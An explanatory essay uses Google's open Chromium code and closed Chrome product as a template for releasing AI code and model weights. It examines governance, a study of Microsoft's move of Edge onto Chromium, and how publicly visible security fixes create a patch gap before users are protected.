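# The Chromium and Chrome split as a template for releasing AI code and models

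## What is open in Chromium, and what does Google keep in Chrome?

Chromium is a web browser whose source code Google publishes for anyone to use and change. Chrome, the browser Google ships to the public, combines Chromium's code with parts and services that Google keeps to itself. The arrangement dates from 2008, and several other browsers now use the same code, including Microsoft Edge, Samsung Internet, Brave, Vivaldi and Opera. A developer of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) could divide a system similarly, publishing an open base that outsiders may build on and shipping a closed product made from it. Whether that would be a good way to release AI code or models depends largely on which parts are open and which are closed, and even for the browser this is harder to determine than short descriptions suggest.

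### The 2008 release

Google launched Chrome on 2 September 2008 and published the code the same day under a permissive BSD licence. Anyone may copy, alter and sell the code, or put it inside a closed product, provided they keep the copyright notice. Ben Goodger, a Google engineer, gave the reasons in Chromium Blog's *Welcome to Chromium* (2008). The main one was to "help drive the web forward", as the open-source projects Firefox and WebKit had done. Goodger hoped that other projects would adopt Chromium's inventions, just as Google had adopted code from them. He also acknowledged that Google would benefit. Better web technology leads to better web applications, so people do more online, and the more they do there, "the more they can use our services".

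That reasoning suits a company that charges nothing for its browser and earns its money elsewhere. But an AI developer that depends on selling access to its model would be giving away something much closer to its product.

Goodger described the release as "all of the code". A month later, Ian Fette, a Google product manager, answered questions about what data the browser sent to the company. His Chromium Blog post, *Google Chrome, Chromium, and Google* (2008), distinguished Chromium from Chrome more exactly. Anyone could compile the Chromium source into a fully working browser. To make Chrome, Google added its name and logo, an automatic updater called GoogleUpdate, and RLZ, a code attached to address-bar searches that recorded, among other things, where a user had obtained Chrome.

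### What Chrome adds now

The list of what Google adds to Chrome has grown since. Google's *Chrome and Chromium*, a page for web developers, has one current version, and the Linux comparison in Chromium's code repository has another, but neither is complete. The additions are of four kinds: closed components, telemetry, services, and work done on the code. An outsider who wanted to match Chrome would have to make up for each in a different way.

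The most obvious closed components are codecs, the software that decodes audio and video. Google licenses the common formats H.264 and AAC for Chrome. A standard Chromium build on Linux lacks both, though it handles AV1, VP9, MP3 and many others, and Linux distributors may change the set. The logo is closed because it is a trademark, which Google does not want to release under the project's open licence, according to Chromium's *Google Chrome branded builds*. The same document instructs engineers who add a trademarked resource to Google's internal repository to put an open substitute into Chromium where possible, so that the feature keeps working in the public build. The option that turns on official Chrome branding is itself public, in Chromium's build settings file *chrome_build.gni* (2015). It is off by default and, according to a comment beside it, needs "extra Google-internal resources".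 Outsiders can therefore see where Chrome departs from Chromium, but they cannot build the Chrome version.

The newest closed component is a language model. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, April 2026) announced that Chrome 148 would include the Prompt API, a programming interface that lets web pages send requests to a language model running on the user's own computer. On Chromium's standard form for such notices, Bogadi confirmed that the feature depends on a model outside the open repository. Chrome uses Gemini Nano, a small Google model. *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), by Tal Marian, an engineer at Island, which sells a Chromium-based browser to businesses, reports that Chromium also lacks the code that runs the model and the prompts that instruct it to summarise a page. Chrome downloads those prompts from Google. Chromium's *Optimization Guide* documentation confirms part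 of this by marking one directory as present only in Google's internal copies of the source.

A browser compiled from the public code therefore has the interface but no model. According to *You can finally use the new Prompt API* (2026), a developer's blog post, such a build reports the model as unavailable on any hardware, and Google has not published Gemini Nano's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Microsoft supplies its own model in Edge. Marian found Gemini Nano's weights in an ordinary file on the computer's disk, and could also decode the downloaded prompts. Users of the feature therefore already have a copy of the "closed" model, but no published release that they can openly build on.

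Popular comparisons of the two browsers tend to omit this component and include one that Chrome no longer has. Android Authority, a consumer technology site, still lists a built-in Flash player as part of Chrome, although Adobe retired Flash at the end of 2020. An older copy of the Chromium comparison for Linux also listed a non-free Flash plugin, but the copy current in June 2026 does not. Android Authority does correctly include Widevine, a module for playing copy-protected video, which both of Google's lists omit. Google's page for web developers mistakenly presents DevTools, the built-in tools for testing and debugging web pages, as something Chrome adds, although Chromium has them too.

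Chromium and Chrome differ in telemetry, the usage and fault data that software sends back to its developer. On Linux, Chromium never reports crashes or usage metrics, while Chrome reports both. In 2008 Fette described Chrome's reports as opt-in and disabled at first. Today Chrome sends them unless the user turns them off, according to Google's *How Chrome keeps your usage statistics and crash reports private*. Usage statistics cover how people use the browser, their settings and its performance. They are sent under a random identifier that Google does not associate with users' accounts, although for signed-in users the data may include age and gender. Crash reports can contain site addresses, the user's activity before the crash and the contents of memory at that moment.

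A Chromium build without these reports can still contact Google. According to Fette, in 2008 both Chromium and Chrome sent what users typed in the address bar to their search provider for suggestions, and sent Google the addresses of pages that failed to load. Google learns about faults from Chrome users' reports and can fix them in the shared code. The maker of another browser can write its own reporting system fairly easily, but it needs many users before the reports are very useful.

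Google's services are harder to replace, because Chromium includes the code for using them but not the servers that provide them. To reach many of these services, a browser needs an API key, a string that identifies the program making the request. Chromium's *API Keys* instructions cover the synchronising of bookmarks and other data between devices, geolocation, and Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites. People who compile Chromium may obtain keys and distribute software containing them, but some services come with little or no quota, and Google does not always sell more. Google also lets only listed test accounts sign in to these browsers, citing security and privacy reasons. The same instructions describe many of the interfaces as "not intended for use in derived products". In 2021 Google closed off some that other browsers had been using, as it announced in the Chromium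 Blog's *Limiting Private API availability in Chromium* (2021). A rival cannot recover such a service by studying the source code, so it has to run its own.

The remaining difference is the work Google puts into testing and updating Chrome. Google tests each version through a series of release channels, from the experimental Canary to Stable, and Chrome downloads its updates automatically. With Chromium on Linux, the testing of new releases depends on whoever packages the browser. So does the state of the sandbox, which confines web content to limit the damage from an attack. Two builds from the same source can therefore differ in safety. Other organisations have to repeat this work or go without it, although Google is not withholding anything it could publish.

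### Open core

Software companies call this kind of arrangement open core. In *Open-Core Licensing*, Lampitt (2009) recalled first writing about the model in August 2008, a few weeks before Chromium appeared, but did not claim to have invented it, since Jaspersoft and other vendors were already using it. Lampitt expected the open core to spread the software and the "crust" of features around it to bring in most of the revenue.

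The original definition of "open core" was narrower than present usage. Kuhn (2010) quoted it in *Does “Open Core” Actually Differ from Proprietary Relicensing?* while criticising the practice. Under that definition, the core is licensed under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide the source on the same terms. A company that wants to embed the core in a closed program pays a fee to avoid that requirement. Customers can also buy a yearly subscription for technical support, legal indemnity and extra features. Kuhn, a free software advocate, had been using "open core" as shorthand for relicensing that "harms software freedom".

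Chrome fits this definition badly. The BSD licence already permits closed products, so Google has no exemption to sell, and Chrome costs nothing. It is open core only in the looser sense that has since become common, of a closed product built on an open base. Google cannot use the BSD licence to charge Microsoft for Edge or to stop any other downstream project (software that others build from the open base). Whatever hold it has over them must come from its services, its name, or its control of the work on the code.

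### The parts of an AI system

People can read a browser's source code to learn how the browser works and compile the same code to get a browser, but no single part of an AI system can be used in both ways.

A chatbot or coding assistant is built around a model, whose behaviour is determined by numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, but reading the weights reveals very little about why it answers as it does. Training code produces the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against training data, which includes huge quantities of text and other material, followed by examples and feedback that shape the model's conduct. The code is readable, but producing a model from it also takes the data and a great deal of computing power, whereas a good computer can compile Chromium given some time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare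 and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

An AI system has other parts besides the model. Inference code loads the trained weights and uses them to compute a response. Agent software gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, along with permissions and a loop that lets it act repeatedly, using the result of each action. Most users use all this through a hosted service, which the developer runs on its own servers with accounts, usage records, and checks on inputs and outputs.

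A developer can open these parts in many combinations. Bengio and colleagues list seven options for releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open. One of them involves fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's weights.

| Release option | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they have no access to the model |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application, such as a mobile chatbot |
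| API access to the model | Send requests to it from their own programs |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune it for their own needs through the developer's interface |
| Open weights | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download all three, under a licence that limits their use |
| Fully open | Download all three, and use, change and share them freely |

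As of February 2026, their examples included Anthropic's Claude 4 for API access, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 for open weights, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, for a full release with restrictions. They also point out that most models people call "open source" are open-weight models, meaning the developer provides the weights without the training data or training code. Meta's Llama models come with inference code only, under a licence that restricts their use. They are less open than Chromium, which has a far more permissive licence and enough source code to rebuild the browser.

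The scale ranks access to the model and to the code and data behind it, but it has no separate row for agent software. A developer could offer its model only through an API and still publish all the code for the program that turns the model into a coding assistant. For AI, "opening the base" could mean publishing the agent software, the weights or the training code, which are very different things to release.

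Agent software is the closest match to Chromium in form because it is ordinary source code that people can read, change and run. However, it does little without a model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer controls it much as Google controls bookmark synchronisation, but the software depends on the model for most of what it does. Chrome's Prompt API already combines a public interface with an unpublished model on a small scale, although that model runs on the user's machine.

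Publishing the weights would give outsiders that central part. They could run the model without the developer's servers and fine-tune it for purposes the developer never planned, and the developer could not recall the copies. The closed product would then consist of the hosted service, the checks on the model's inputs and outputs, and perhaps the agent software.

Publishing the training code without the trained model would let researchers examine how the developer shapes a model's behaviour, and they might reuse parts of the code on much smaller models. They would also need the data and the computing budget to train a frontier model, and the few organisations that have both are mostly the developer's competitors.

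## Who gains from the open base, and who controls it?

Google's competitors are among the main users of Chromium. Microsoft joined them late, announcing on 6 December 2018 that it would rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium and abandon Edge's own closed engine, the software that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. The new version came out on 15 January 2020. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) uses the switch to study what happens when a large company starts building its product on someone else's open base. It finds gains for both Microsoft and the Chromium project, although several of its headline figures look smaller when checked against its tables.

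### How the study works

Chromium might have attracted more work after 2018 even without Microsoft. To allow for this, Haese and Peukert used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in Chromium and subtracts the change over the same period in similar projects that Microsoft did not join. These were Gecko, the open engine of Mozilla's Firefox, and WebKit, the open engine of Apple's Safari. The basic equation is

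$$Y_{it} = \alpha + \beta_1 A_t + \beta_2 R_t + C_i(\beta_3 + \beta_4 A_t + \beta_5 R_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for project $i$ at time $t$, such as the number of commits (changes accepted into the code) per day. $A_t$ equals 1 between the announcement and the release, $R_t$ equals 1 after the release, and $C_i$ equals 1 for Chromium. The estimates that matter are $\beta_4$ and $\beta_5$, Chromium's extra change in each period. Most outcomes are in logarithms, so a coefficient $b$ means a change of $e^b - 1$. A coefficient of 0.17, for example, is a rise of about 19%.

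The method assumes that, without the announcement, Chromium would have followed the same trend as the other two projects. The trends before the announcement were similar enough to make this plausible, but both projects are smaller than Chromium, and WebKit is only about a fifth of its size. Haese and Peukert therefore repeated the test with Linux, which is about as large as Chromium. Two of the three versions of that test agreed with the main result.

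### What the Chromium project gained

Commits to Chromium rose 19% relative to the other engines while Microsoft was preparing the new Edge. Most of the increase came from Microsoft itself, which had contributed almost nothing before 2018. After the release, the difference in commits was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the number of people reviewing code grew by about 17% relative to the other projects.

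Haese and Peukert report that contributions from people at neither Google nor Microsoft rose by 6%, despite a common worry that other contributors leave when a large company moves in. This result is weaker than it sounds. Relative to Google's commits, outside commits rose 30% before the release but only 1% after it. The 6% seems to combine that 1% with the 5% growth in Google's commits. The regression's baseline works out to about eight outside commits on a typical day, compared with about 130 from Google, so a 6% rise is about one extra commit every two days.

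The precision of the estimate is also unknown. The paper gives a standard error of 0.00, but its method would yield zero with any data, because the model fits a separate average to each of three groups in each period and then clusters the errors by those same groups. Still, the evidence suggests that outsiders stayed, and some of the new outsiders had previously worked on Microsoft's other open projects.

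In the paper's turnover data, 66% of contributors after the announcement had not contributed in the year before it. That figure covers Gecko and WebKit as well as Chromium, and it compares one year with the following three, a longer period that would bring in more newcomers anyway. The departures are more informative. Of 1,571 people who had worked only on Chromium in the year before the announcement, 897 continued as before, 174 also began contributing to a competing engine, 494 stopped contributing, and only six left Chromium for a competitor.

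The largest effect was on security. After the release, the number of people credited with reporting vulnerabilities in Edge rose 271% relative to Firefox and Safari. Based on the same coefficients, Edge's own count rose by about 134%, and the rest of the difference comes from a fall in reporters for the other two browsers. Haese and Peukert acknowledge that security specialists, who are limited in number, may have shifted their attention to Chromium, so part of Edge's gain may have been a loss elsewhere.

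Microsoft had also begun paying for reports of flaws in the new Edge in August 2019, in a programme much like Google's for Chrome. The paper gives these payments as a possible explanation for the result, and a company can pay for reports on a closed product too. The shared code still matters because a flaw reported to Microsoft may also affect Chrome, Opera and other Chromium browsers, and one fix can then serve them all.

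### What Microsoft gained and gave up

For years, Edge had lagged behind its competitors in the features it offered to web pages. The last version on Microsoft's own engine lacked 126 features Chrome had, and the first Chromium version had nearly all of them. But Microsoft dropped 16 of the 17 features that Edge had and Chrome lacked. Haese and Peukert point out that dropping features can demotivate the engineers who built them. Their data cover only what web pages can use, so they exclude differences in the browser's own interface, such as the AI assistant Microsoft later added to Edge's toolbar.

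The average time between major releases of Edge fell from 203 days to 53 after Microsoft moved the browser to Chromium. But Microsoft also stopped tying Edge's updates to those of Windows at the same time, and according to the paper, the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

Edge also became slower. In repeated tests with one page from Wikipedia and one from Craigslist, the two pages together took about 3.0 seconds to load in the old Edge and 3.8 in the new one, while Firefox improved from 4.2 seconds to 3.8. Edge therefore lost its lead of about 1.2 seconds over Firefox and ended up level with its competitors, at least on these two simple pages.

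In data from 35 industrial countries, Edge's market share rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to browsers outside the Chromium family. The estimate is only weakly significant, and the comparison group includes Internet Explorer, Microsoft's older browser. When Edge and Internet Explorer are counted together, Microsoft's share did not change significantly, so many of Edge's new users had probably already been using a Microsoft browser. Others came from smaller Chromium-based browsers. Google gained a large new contributor to its code, with no visible loss of Chrome users to Edge.

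Chrome already led the market, though, and Google promotes it through its search engine and other products. An AI developer without those advantages could not count on the same outcome.

### The test on AI code

Microsoft's switch is a single case of one large company joining a project that another already ran. To see whether the pattern was more general, Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 AI repositories on GitHub, where developers publish and work on code. The sample included widely used libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and Scikit-learn. They looked for the first commit by a company that had not been involved at the start, and compared activity before and after it.

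Activity rose both in repositories started by companies and in those started by individuals or communities. Owners' monthly commits rose by roughly a third or somewhat more. Outsiders' commits rose by about 95% in the company repositories and 77% in the community ones, as far as the coefficients can be converted into percentages. Activity was still above its earlier level a year later.

These increases are much larger than the one in Chromium, but the evidence that companies caused them is weaker. Companies choose which projects to join and when, and they have good reason to pick those that are already growing quickly. The study also counts a single commit from one employee as a company's entry. Still, it found no sign of outsiders leaving when companies arrive. It covered AI code and did not examine whether people would help improve a published model's weights.

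### Who decides what goes into Chromium

Google made over 100,000 commits to Chromium in 2024, about 94% of the total, according to *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025), a post on Google's own blog. Everyone else, including Microsoft, made roughly 6,000. A commit may be a one-line correction or a major feature, so the percentage is only a crude measure of who does the work, but the imbalance is very large. Google also runs thousands of servers that test the code continuously, and handles hundreds of incoming bug reports a day. Sreekanta puts the cost of maintenance alone at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

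Chromium's written rules let outsiders gain some control over the code. Under its *Code Reviews* policy, someone other than the author must review every change, and an "owner" of each directory it touches must approve it. Owners are experienced contributors chosen by the directory's existing owners, and the policy does not require them to work for Google. Committers can review other people's changes and submit approved ones. According to Chromium's *Become a Committer* guide, a candidate needs three existing committers to vouch for them. The project also used to require a certain number of accepted changes, but it had dropped that requirement by September 2026.

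Above the owners are the Chrome Area Tech Leads, who settle disputes over the removal of an owner and can override the need for owners' approval on any change. Chromium's *ATL_OWNERS* file listed three of them in version 120, all with chromium.org addresses. The three very probably worked for Google, because almost all commits from such addresses come from Google employees, according to data that Haese and Peukert obtained. Only Google's staff can take turns at the daily work of keeping the shared code in working order, partly because the job can require tools and access that are not public.

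Until 24 March 2021, committers could bypass Chromium's review and approval requirements, and the project's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* notice says this happened more often inside Google than outside. Chromium's review software now blocks committers from bypassing the requirements.

The BSD licence lets anyone who dislikes Google's decisions take the code and develop it separately. But a company that did so would have to take over the maintenance that Google now pays for, or keep importing Google's changes and adapting them to its own version. That work would become more expensive as the two versions diverged. Google's influence over other browsers seems to rest more on this cost than on any rule about who may approve a change.

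Other companies can now share some of the cost. On 9 January 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched Supporters of Chromium-Based Browsers, a fund backed by Google, Meta, Microsoft and Opera. It pays for open development around Chromium, and a technical advisory committee is meant to guide that funding. Microsoft (2025) said it hoped the fund would bring in more varied contributors by giving other organisations a neutral channel.

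The Linux Foundation announced that the Chromium projects would remain under their existing governance. The fund's committee can therefore help decide what the fund pays for, but Chromium's owners still decide whether to accept the resulting code. Meta handed PyTorch's governance to the Linux Foundation in 2022, a step Google has not taken with Chromium. Yue and Nagle, whom Haese and Peukert cite, found that moving a project from a company to a non-profit can bring in more contributions from other companies.

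### How Google cut off Chrome sync in 2021

Google can also restrict other browsers without changing the shared code. On 15 January 2021, Google announced on the Chromium Blog that an audit had found third-party browsers using services it intended only for itself, mainly Chrome sync, which synchronises bookmarks and passwords. Google said it would limit access from 15 March.

The change mattered most to Linux distributions, which compile Chromium themselves and give it to their users. In 2013 a member of the Chrome team had given the packagers who prepare these builds extra quota and permission to include Google API keys. Packagers now asked for an explanation in the mailing-list thread *Update on Google API usage in Chromium*, which Pranke (2021) brought to Google's attention.

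Google's reasons changed during the exchange. In its first e-mail, Google said the change was part of an effort to make user data more secure, but that it had no reason to believe anyone was abusing the data. Five days later Jochen Eisinger, a director of engineering at Google, wrote that it was "not a security nor an infrastructure cost decision". He said the purpose was to bring the use of Google's internal interfaces into line with its policies. He also said at first that the colleague who gave the 2013 permission had lacked the authority to change the terms. When that colleague replied that lawyers, engineers and a vice-president had approved it, Eisinger accepted that the exception had been sound at the time, but said Google could no longer grant it.

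The security explanation was weak because Chrome's own keys had been public since 2012, as the packager for Arch Linux pointed out. Taking keys away from Linux distributions therefore did little to protect anyone. Google had no plans to build an alternative interface, and when one company offered to pay for access, Eisinger replied that it had never been for sale. Safe Browsing stayed available, but it took several days of confused discussion to establish this.

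The distributions responded differently. Fedora and openSUSE removed the keys early. ZDNet's *Fedora preemptively turns off Chromium usage of private Google Sync APIs* quotes Fedora's maintainer telling users that Google was "just requiring that everyone use Chrome". Arch developers disagreed in *Chromium losing Sync support on March 15*, a discussion started by Foutras (2021). Some wanted to use Chrome's public keys, others feared legal trouble, and several proposed dropping Chromium altogether. One objected that Google's services had never been open source and that the browser was still free software without them. Slackware's packager had said that Chromium would be worthless to users without sync, but switched to a version with Google's services stripped out.

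Corbet (2021), in *The endless browser wars*, expected many distributions to remove Chromium, but Debian was still packaging it more than thirty versions later. The browser worked as before, and anyone willing to run servers could replace the missing service, as the makers of Brave had already done.

### Does governance matter more than openness?

In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Haese and Peukert argue that policymakers should pay less attention to whether a shared core is open and more to how it is governed, including who maintains it, who decides which features to adopt, and how the maintainers settle disputes. They say governments should ask AI developers for weights and also for information about training data, training procedures, the range of contributors and the time taken to fix vulnerabilities. They also want competition authorities to treat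 shared infrastructure as a possible source of market power.

They give three examples of what can go wrong. The company behind the search engine Elasticsearch changed the software's licence in 2021, and part of its community left to build alternatives. After Oracle took over the programming language Java, many developers criticised it for putting profit first. In 2014 a serious flaw in OpenSSL, security software that much of the internet relied on, exposed how few resources its maintainers had.

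Chromium supports much of this argument. Google took sync away from the packagers without changing any public code, and their right to read and copy that code gave them no say in the decision. But openness limited the damage, because they could keep shipping the browser. Openness also let Elasticsearch's users leave. A better governed project with a restrictive licence would have left both groups more dependent on the owner's goodwill. OpenSSL's failure was different because its main problem was a lack of money and staff, which Chromium does not have as long as Google pays.

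In the study's AI repositories, outside contributions rose after a company joined, whether a company or a community had started the project. This suggests that people will contribute under quite different arrangements. The data do not show how much influence those contributors have, so the study does not settle the question either.

### What could carry over to AI

These findings apply most directly to agent software, inference code and the libraries that AI developers share. Outsiders can change a few lines of such code, test it on an ordinary computer and submit the change, much as they do with Chromium. If a developer published its agent software, competitors would probably use it and some would contribute improvements, but the developer would probably still do most of the work itself.

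Contributing to model weights is much harder than contributing to code. An outsider can fine-tune a published model at modest cost, but this may change billions of numbers that no reviewer can read, so the developer would have to test the whole model again before accepting the result. A correction to Chromium's code also carries forward into later versions, whereas a newly trained model does not inherit changes to an old model's weights. Outsiders could instead contribute training examples and tests, which the developer can inspect and reuse.

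Paying people to find faults should work for models too, and does not require publishing the weights. Microsoft's gains from Chromium carry over to open models more readily than Google's. A company that downloads a strong model gets its abilities immediately, as Edge got Chrome's features, but the original developer may get little usable work in return.

How much control a developer keeps also depends on what it opens. OpenAI built its ChatGPT Atlas browser on Chromium in 2025, and Atlas could still display web pages if Google closed another private service. An agent program that lost access to a hosted model would stop working unless its makers could substitute another model. If a developer had published its model's weights, it could not recall them. Its control over downstream projects would instead come from the next model, because it could decline to publish that model and few of those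 projects could afford to train their own.

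## What happens when security fixes are public before users have them?

Google fixes security flaws in Chromium's public code, where anyone can read a fix immediately, but users remain exposed until a new version of Chrome reaches their computers and they restart the browser. Security engineers call this delay the patch gap, and they call an attack that exploits an already fixed flaw an N-day attack. An AI developer that published its agent software would have a patch gap too, and its length would depend mostly on how quickly the developer could deliver updates.

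### From report to restart

Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes what happens when an outsider reports a flaw. At first only the reporter and a few people who need to know can see the report. A security engineer called a shepherd checks that the flaw is real and new, judges how severe it is, works out which versions have it and assigns it to a developer. The developer writes a fix and a test to make sure the flaw does not come back. Both go into the main branch, the shared code from which future versions are made. The fix is then public, but ordinary users do not have it yet.

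A fix could take weeks to reach users if it waited for the next major version, so for serious flaws the security team can approve copying the fix into the version people are using. Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility* gives a hypothetical example in which an outsider reports a dangerous memory error while Chrome 121 is current. A developer fixes it within a day or two, the fix spends some time in the Canary channel, and Google ships it in the following week's update of Chrome 121.

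The last step happens on the user's computer. Since 2008 Chrome has downloaded updates in the background, but it applies them only when the browser restarts. Arntz (2026) points out in *Google pushes second Chrome update this week* that people who never close the browser can fall behind.

### What a fix gives away

A flaw may involve only a few lines of code among millions, and a public fix shows which lines they are. An attacker can compare the code before and after the change, work out how to trigger the flaw, and try it on browsers that have not been updated. A test published with the fix can also help the attacker, since it may recreate the conditions that trigger the flaw.

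Chromium's *You’ve just been assigned a security bug…* tells developers not to hide that a change fixes a security flaw, and to describe the mistaken assumption behind the flaw. Many of Chrome's most serious flaws are "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it for other purposes. A good description of the fix explains what the program released too early and why. Reviewers and later maintainers need that explanation, and vaguer wording would probably not delay for long a skilled attacker, who can read the changed code.

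According to cur.at's *Researcher publishes Google Chrome exploit*, István Kurucsai, a researcher at the security company Exodus Intelligence, published working attack code for a flaw in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, when Chrome 73 was the current version. Developers had already fixed the flaw in V8 but not in the Chrome that people were using, and Kurucsai wanted to draw attention to that delay. Google does not know which fixed flaws attackers will exploit, so it treats every critical or high-severity one as if they will, as it explained in BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* (2023).

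### Why bug reports stay hidden for 14 weeks

The original bug report can be more useful to an attacker than the fix, because it may include steps to reproduce the bug, an analysis of it and a working demonstration. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* says that only the security team and the engineers working on the fix can see reports of medium severity or above.

Once a developer marks the bug as fixed, Chromium's automation opens the report to a list of outside organisations and individuals. The list is open to companies that make Chromium-based products, distributors of operating systems that include Chromium, and people who do a lot to fix its security bugs. Making anti-malware products is not enough to qualify. Fourteen weeks after the bug was marked as fixed, the automation opens the report to everyone, unless someone has placed it under an embargo.

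According to an older version of Chromium's rules, the delay was set at 14 weeks because a fix generally needed 12 weeks, or two release cycles, to reach users through the normal process, which left a small margin. Releases are now much faster, but the rule had not changed by July 2026. The current version says the delay gives important fixes time to ship and users time to update. The delay also protects people who use other products containing the same code. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release note for Chrome 153, adds that Google will keep a report closed if the flaw is in a library that other projects use and have not yet fixed.

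### The disclosure error of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the automation published a report about an unfixed flaw, including its attack code. Lyra Rebane, an independent security researcher, had reported the flaw privately in late 2022. According to devtake's *Google's bug tracker auto-published exploit code for an unpatched Chromium flaw*, the bug was marked as fixed on 12 February 2026 even though no fix had gone into the code. That started the 14-week countdown to publication. Rebane confirmed on the day the report was published that the flaw was still present in Edge and in a development version of Chrome. Google hid the report again, but other sites had already copied it.

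ToolsLib, a software site relaying a report by BleepingComputer, also says that the bug was marked as fixed in February although no patch had shipped. Android Authority's *Your browser could already be part of a botnet* (2026) reports that there was still no publicly confirmed fix on 21 May, about 41 months after Rebane's report.

The 14 weeks start when the bug's status changes, which is only a rough sign that users are safe. Chromium tells developers to mark a bug as fixed as soon as the change enters the code, because this starts the process of releasing the fix. Google's staff verify the security fixes in each update just before its release, but the published rules do not require that check before a report becomes public. The automation also publishes reports that were closed as duplicates or because nobody intends to fix the bug. A developer copying this system could count from the fix's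 release instead.

Secrecy had not served users well either. Google kept the report private for more than three years without fixing the flaw, and outsiders who did not know about it could not press for a fix.

### More flaws found, more fixes on view

The number of public fixes rose sharply in 2026. Google's *Stronger with every update* (30 July 2026) reports that the Chrome Security Team fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The average rose from fewer than 47 per version to 536.

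Google attributes the increase largely to AI. In early 2026 it built an agent system that used its Gemini model to search Chrome's code for flaws. The system can now also use other models, including open-weight ones, and draws on records of past vulnerabilities and the full history of the code. It searches the same code repeatedly because a model may find a flaw on one pass that it missed on an earlier one. A separate "critic" agent consults developers' notes on which parts of the program should trust each other. One flaw the system found was more than 13 years old and could have let an attacker who had taken over a web page's process read files on the computer.

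AI also helps with the later steps. Sorting a report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes or more, and software now does much of this work. For most flaws, one agent proposes several fixes, a critic agent evaluates them, and other agents write tests. A human developer then reviews the result. Google also scans new changes for flaws, and says this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May.

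By the end of July, Google had fixed over 1,800 Chrome bugs that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Arntz (2026), in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*, reports 230 security fixes in Chrome 153 in September and 204 in Chrome 158 in November.

Each of these fixes removes a flaw, but until users have the fix, it is also a public clue to that flaw. If the 1,072 fixes had entered the code evenly over two four-week release cycles, about 19 would have entered each day. With an average wait of 3.5 days for a release, about 67 would have been public but unreleased at any moment. Attackers can use AI too, and Google gives "fast-moving, AI-powered attacks" as its reason for releasing fixes more often.

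Google has released major versions of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four since Chrome 153 on 8 September 2026. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, give a shorter patch gap (the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users) as one reason, and say that Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are also adopting faster schedules. Between major versions, Google had been issuing security updates weekly, and in July it was piloting two a week. On 11 November it released 83 security fixes two days after the previous update.

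Google is also trying to shorten the wait for a restart. Chrome runs as several processes, with separate ones for displaying web pages and for graphics. "Dynamic patching", which was still in development in July, would replace these one at a time while the browser stayed open, so most updates would not need a full restart. On Macs, Chrome can keep running with no windows open, and it already restarts itself when this happens if an update is waiting.

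### How much time faster releases save

Suppose that fixes enter the code at random times and each goes into the next release. If releases are $T$ days apart, the average wait is $T/2$, which is 3.5 days with weekly releases and 1.75 days with two evenly spaced releases a week. Uneven spacing makes the average longer. If the two releases came two days apart and then five, it would be

$$\frac{2^2 + 5^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 2.07 \text{ days}$$

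because more fixes arrive during the long interval, and they also wait longer.

Users then have to restart, and users of a downstream project also have to wait for its developers. The table uses an average of three days for users to restart, and seven days after Google's release for a downstream project to adapt, test and ship the fix. Both figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

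| Average delay in days | Weekly releases | Two releases a week |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for Chrome's next release | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Wait for a restart (assumed) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total for a Chrome user** | **6.5** | **4.75** |
| Extra wait for the downstream project (assumed) | 7 | 7 |
| **Total for a downstream user** | **13.5** | **11.75** |

The second weekly release shortens everyone's delay by 1.75 days, which is 27% of the Chrome user's delay but only 13% of the downstream user's. If dynamic patching also cut the wait for a restart to half a day, the Chrome user's total delay would fall from 4.75 days to 2.25, a larger reduction than the second release provides.

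The patch gap is longer than the wait for the next scheduled update, because a fix needs testing and approval before it can go into a release. When Google moved to weekly updates in 2023, the average gap was 15 days, down from 35 some years earlier, according to Computer Weekly. Updates had been two weeks apart, so the average wait for the next one accounts for about seven of the 15 days. Testing, approval and copying the fix between versions presumably took most of the other eight. Google's figure also excludes the time before users restart their browsers, since Amy Ressler of the Chrome security team, quoted by Duo, defined the gap as ending when the fix ships.

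Downstream projects also can't rely on Google to identify every security fix they need, because Google labels and fixes security bugs according to whether they affect Chrome as Google builds it. A bug that is harmless in Chrome may be dangerous in a product built with different settings, and Google may fix it publicly without identifying it as a security problem. The Chrome Security FAQ says each downstream project is responsible for understanding the code it ships. It also warns that copying individual fixes into old versions does not always work, and recommends moving to the latest version instead.

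### What this means for published agent software

Agent software has its own security flaws. For example, the code that decides which commands an agent may run without asking the user might contain a mistake. If the developer publishes that code, outsiders can find and report the mistake, but attackers can also study the code and, later, the fix.

Google distributes Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser that programmers control automatically and that does not update itself. The FAQ in Chromium's documentation warns that it is unsafe for visiting untrusted websites, because flaws become easier to exploit once their fixes are public. People who run AI agents in automated systems may also keep to one version so that nothing changes unexpectedly. Agents often work with web pages, e-mails and code written by strangers, so an outdated agent may be exposed to the kind of untrusted material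 the FAQ warns about.

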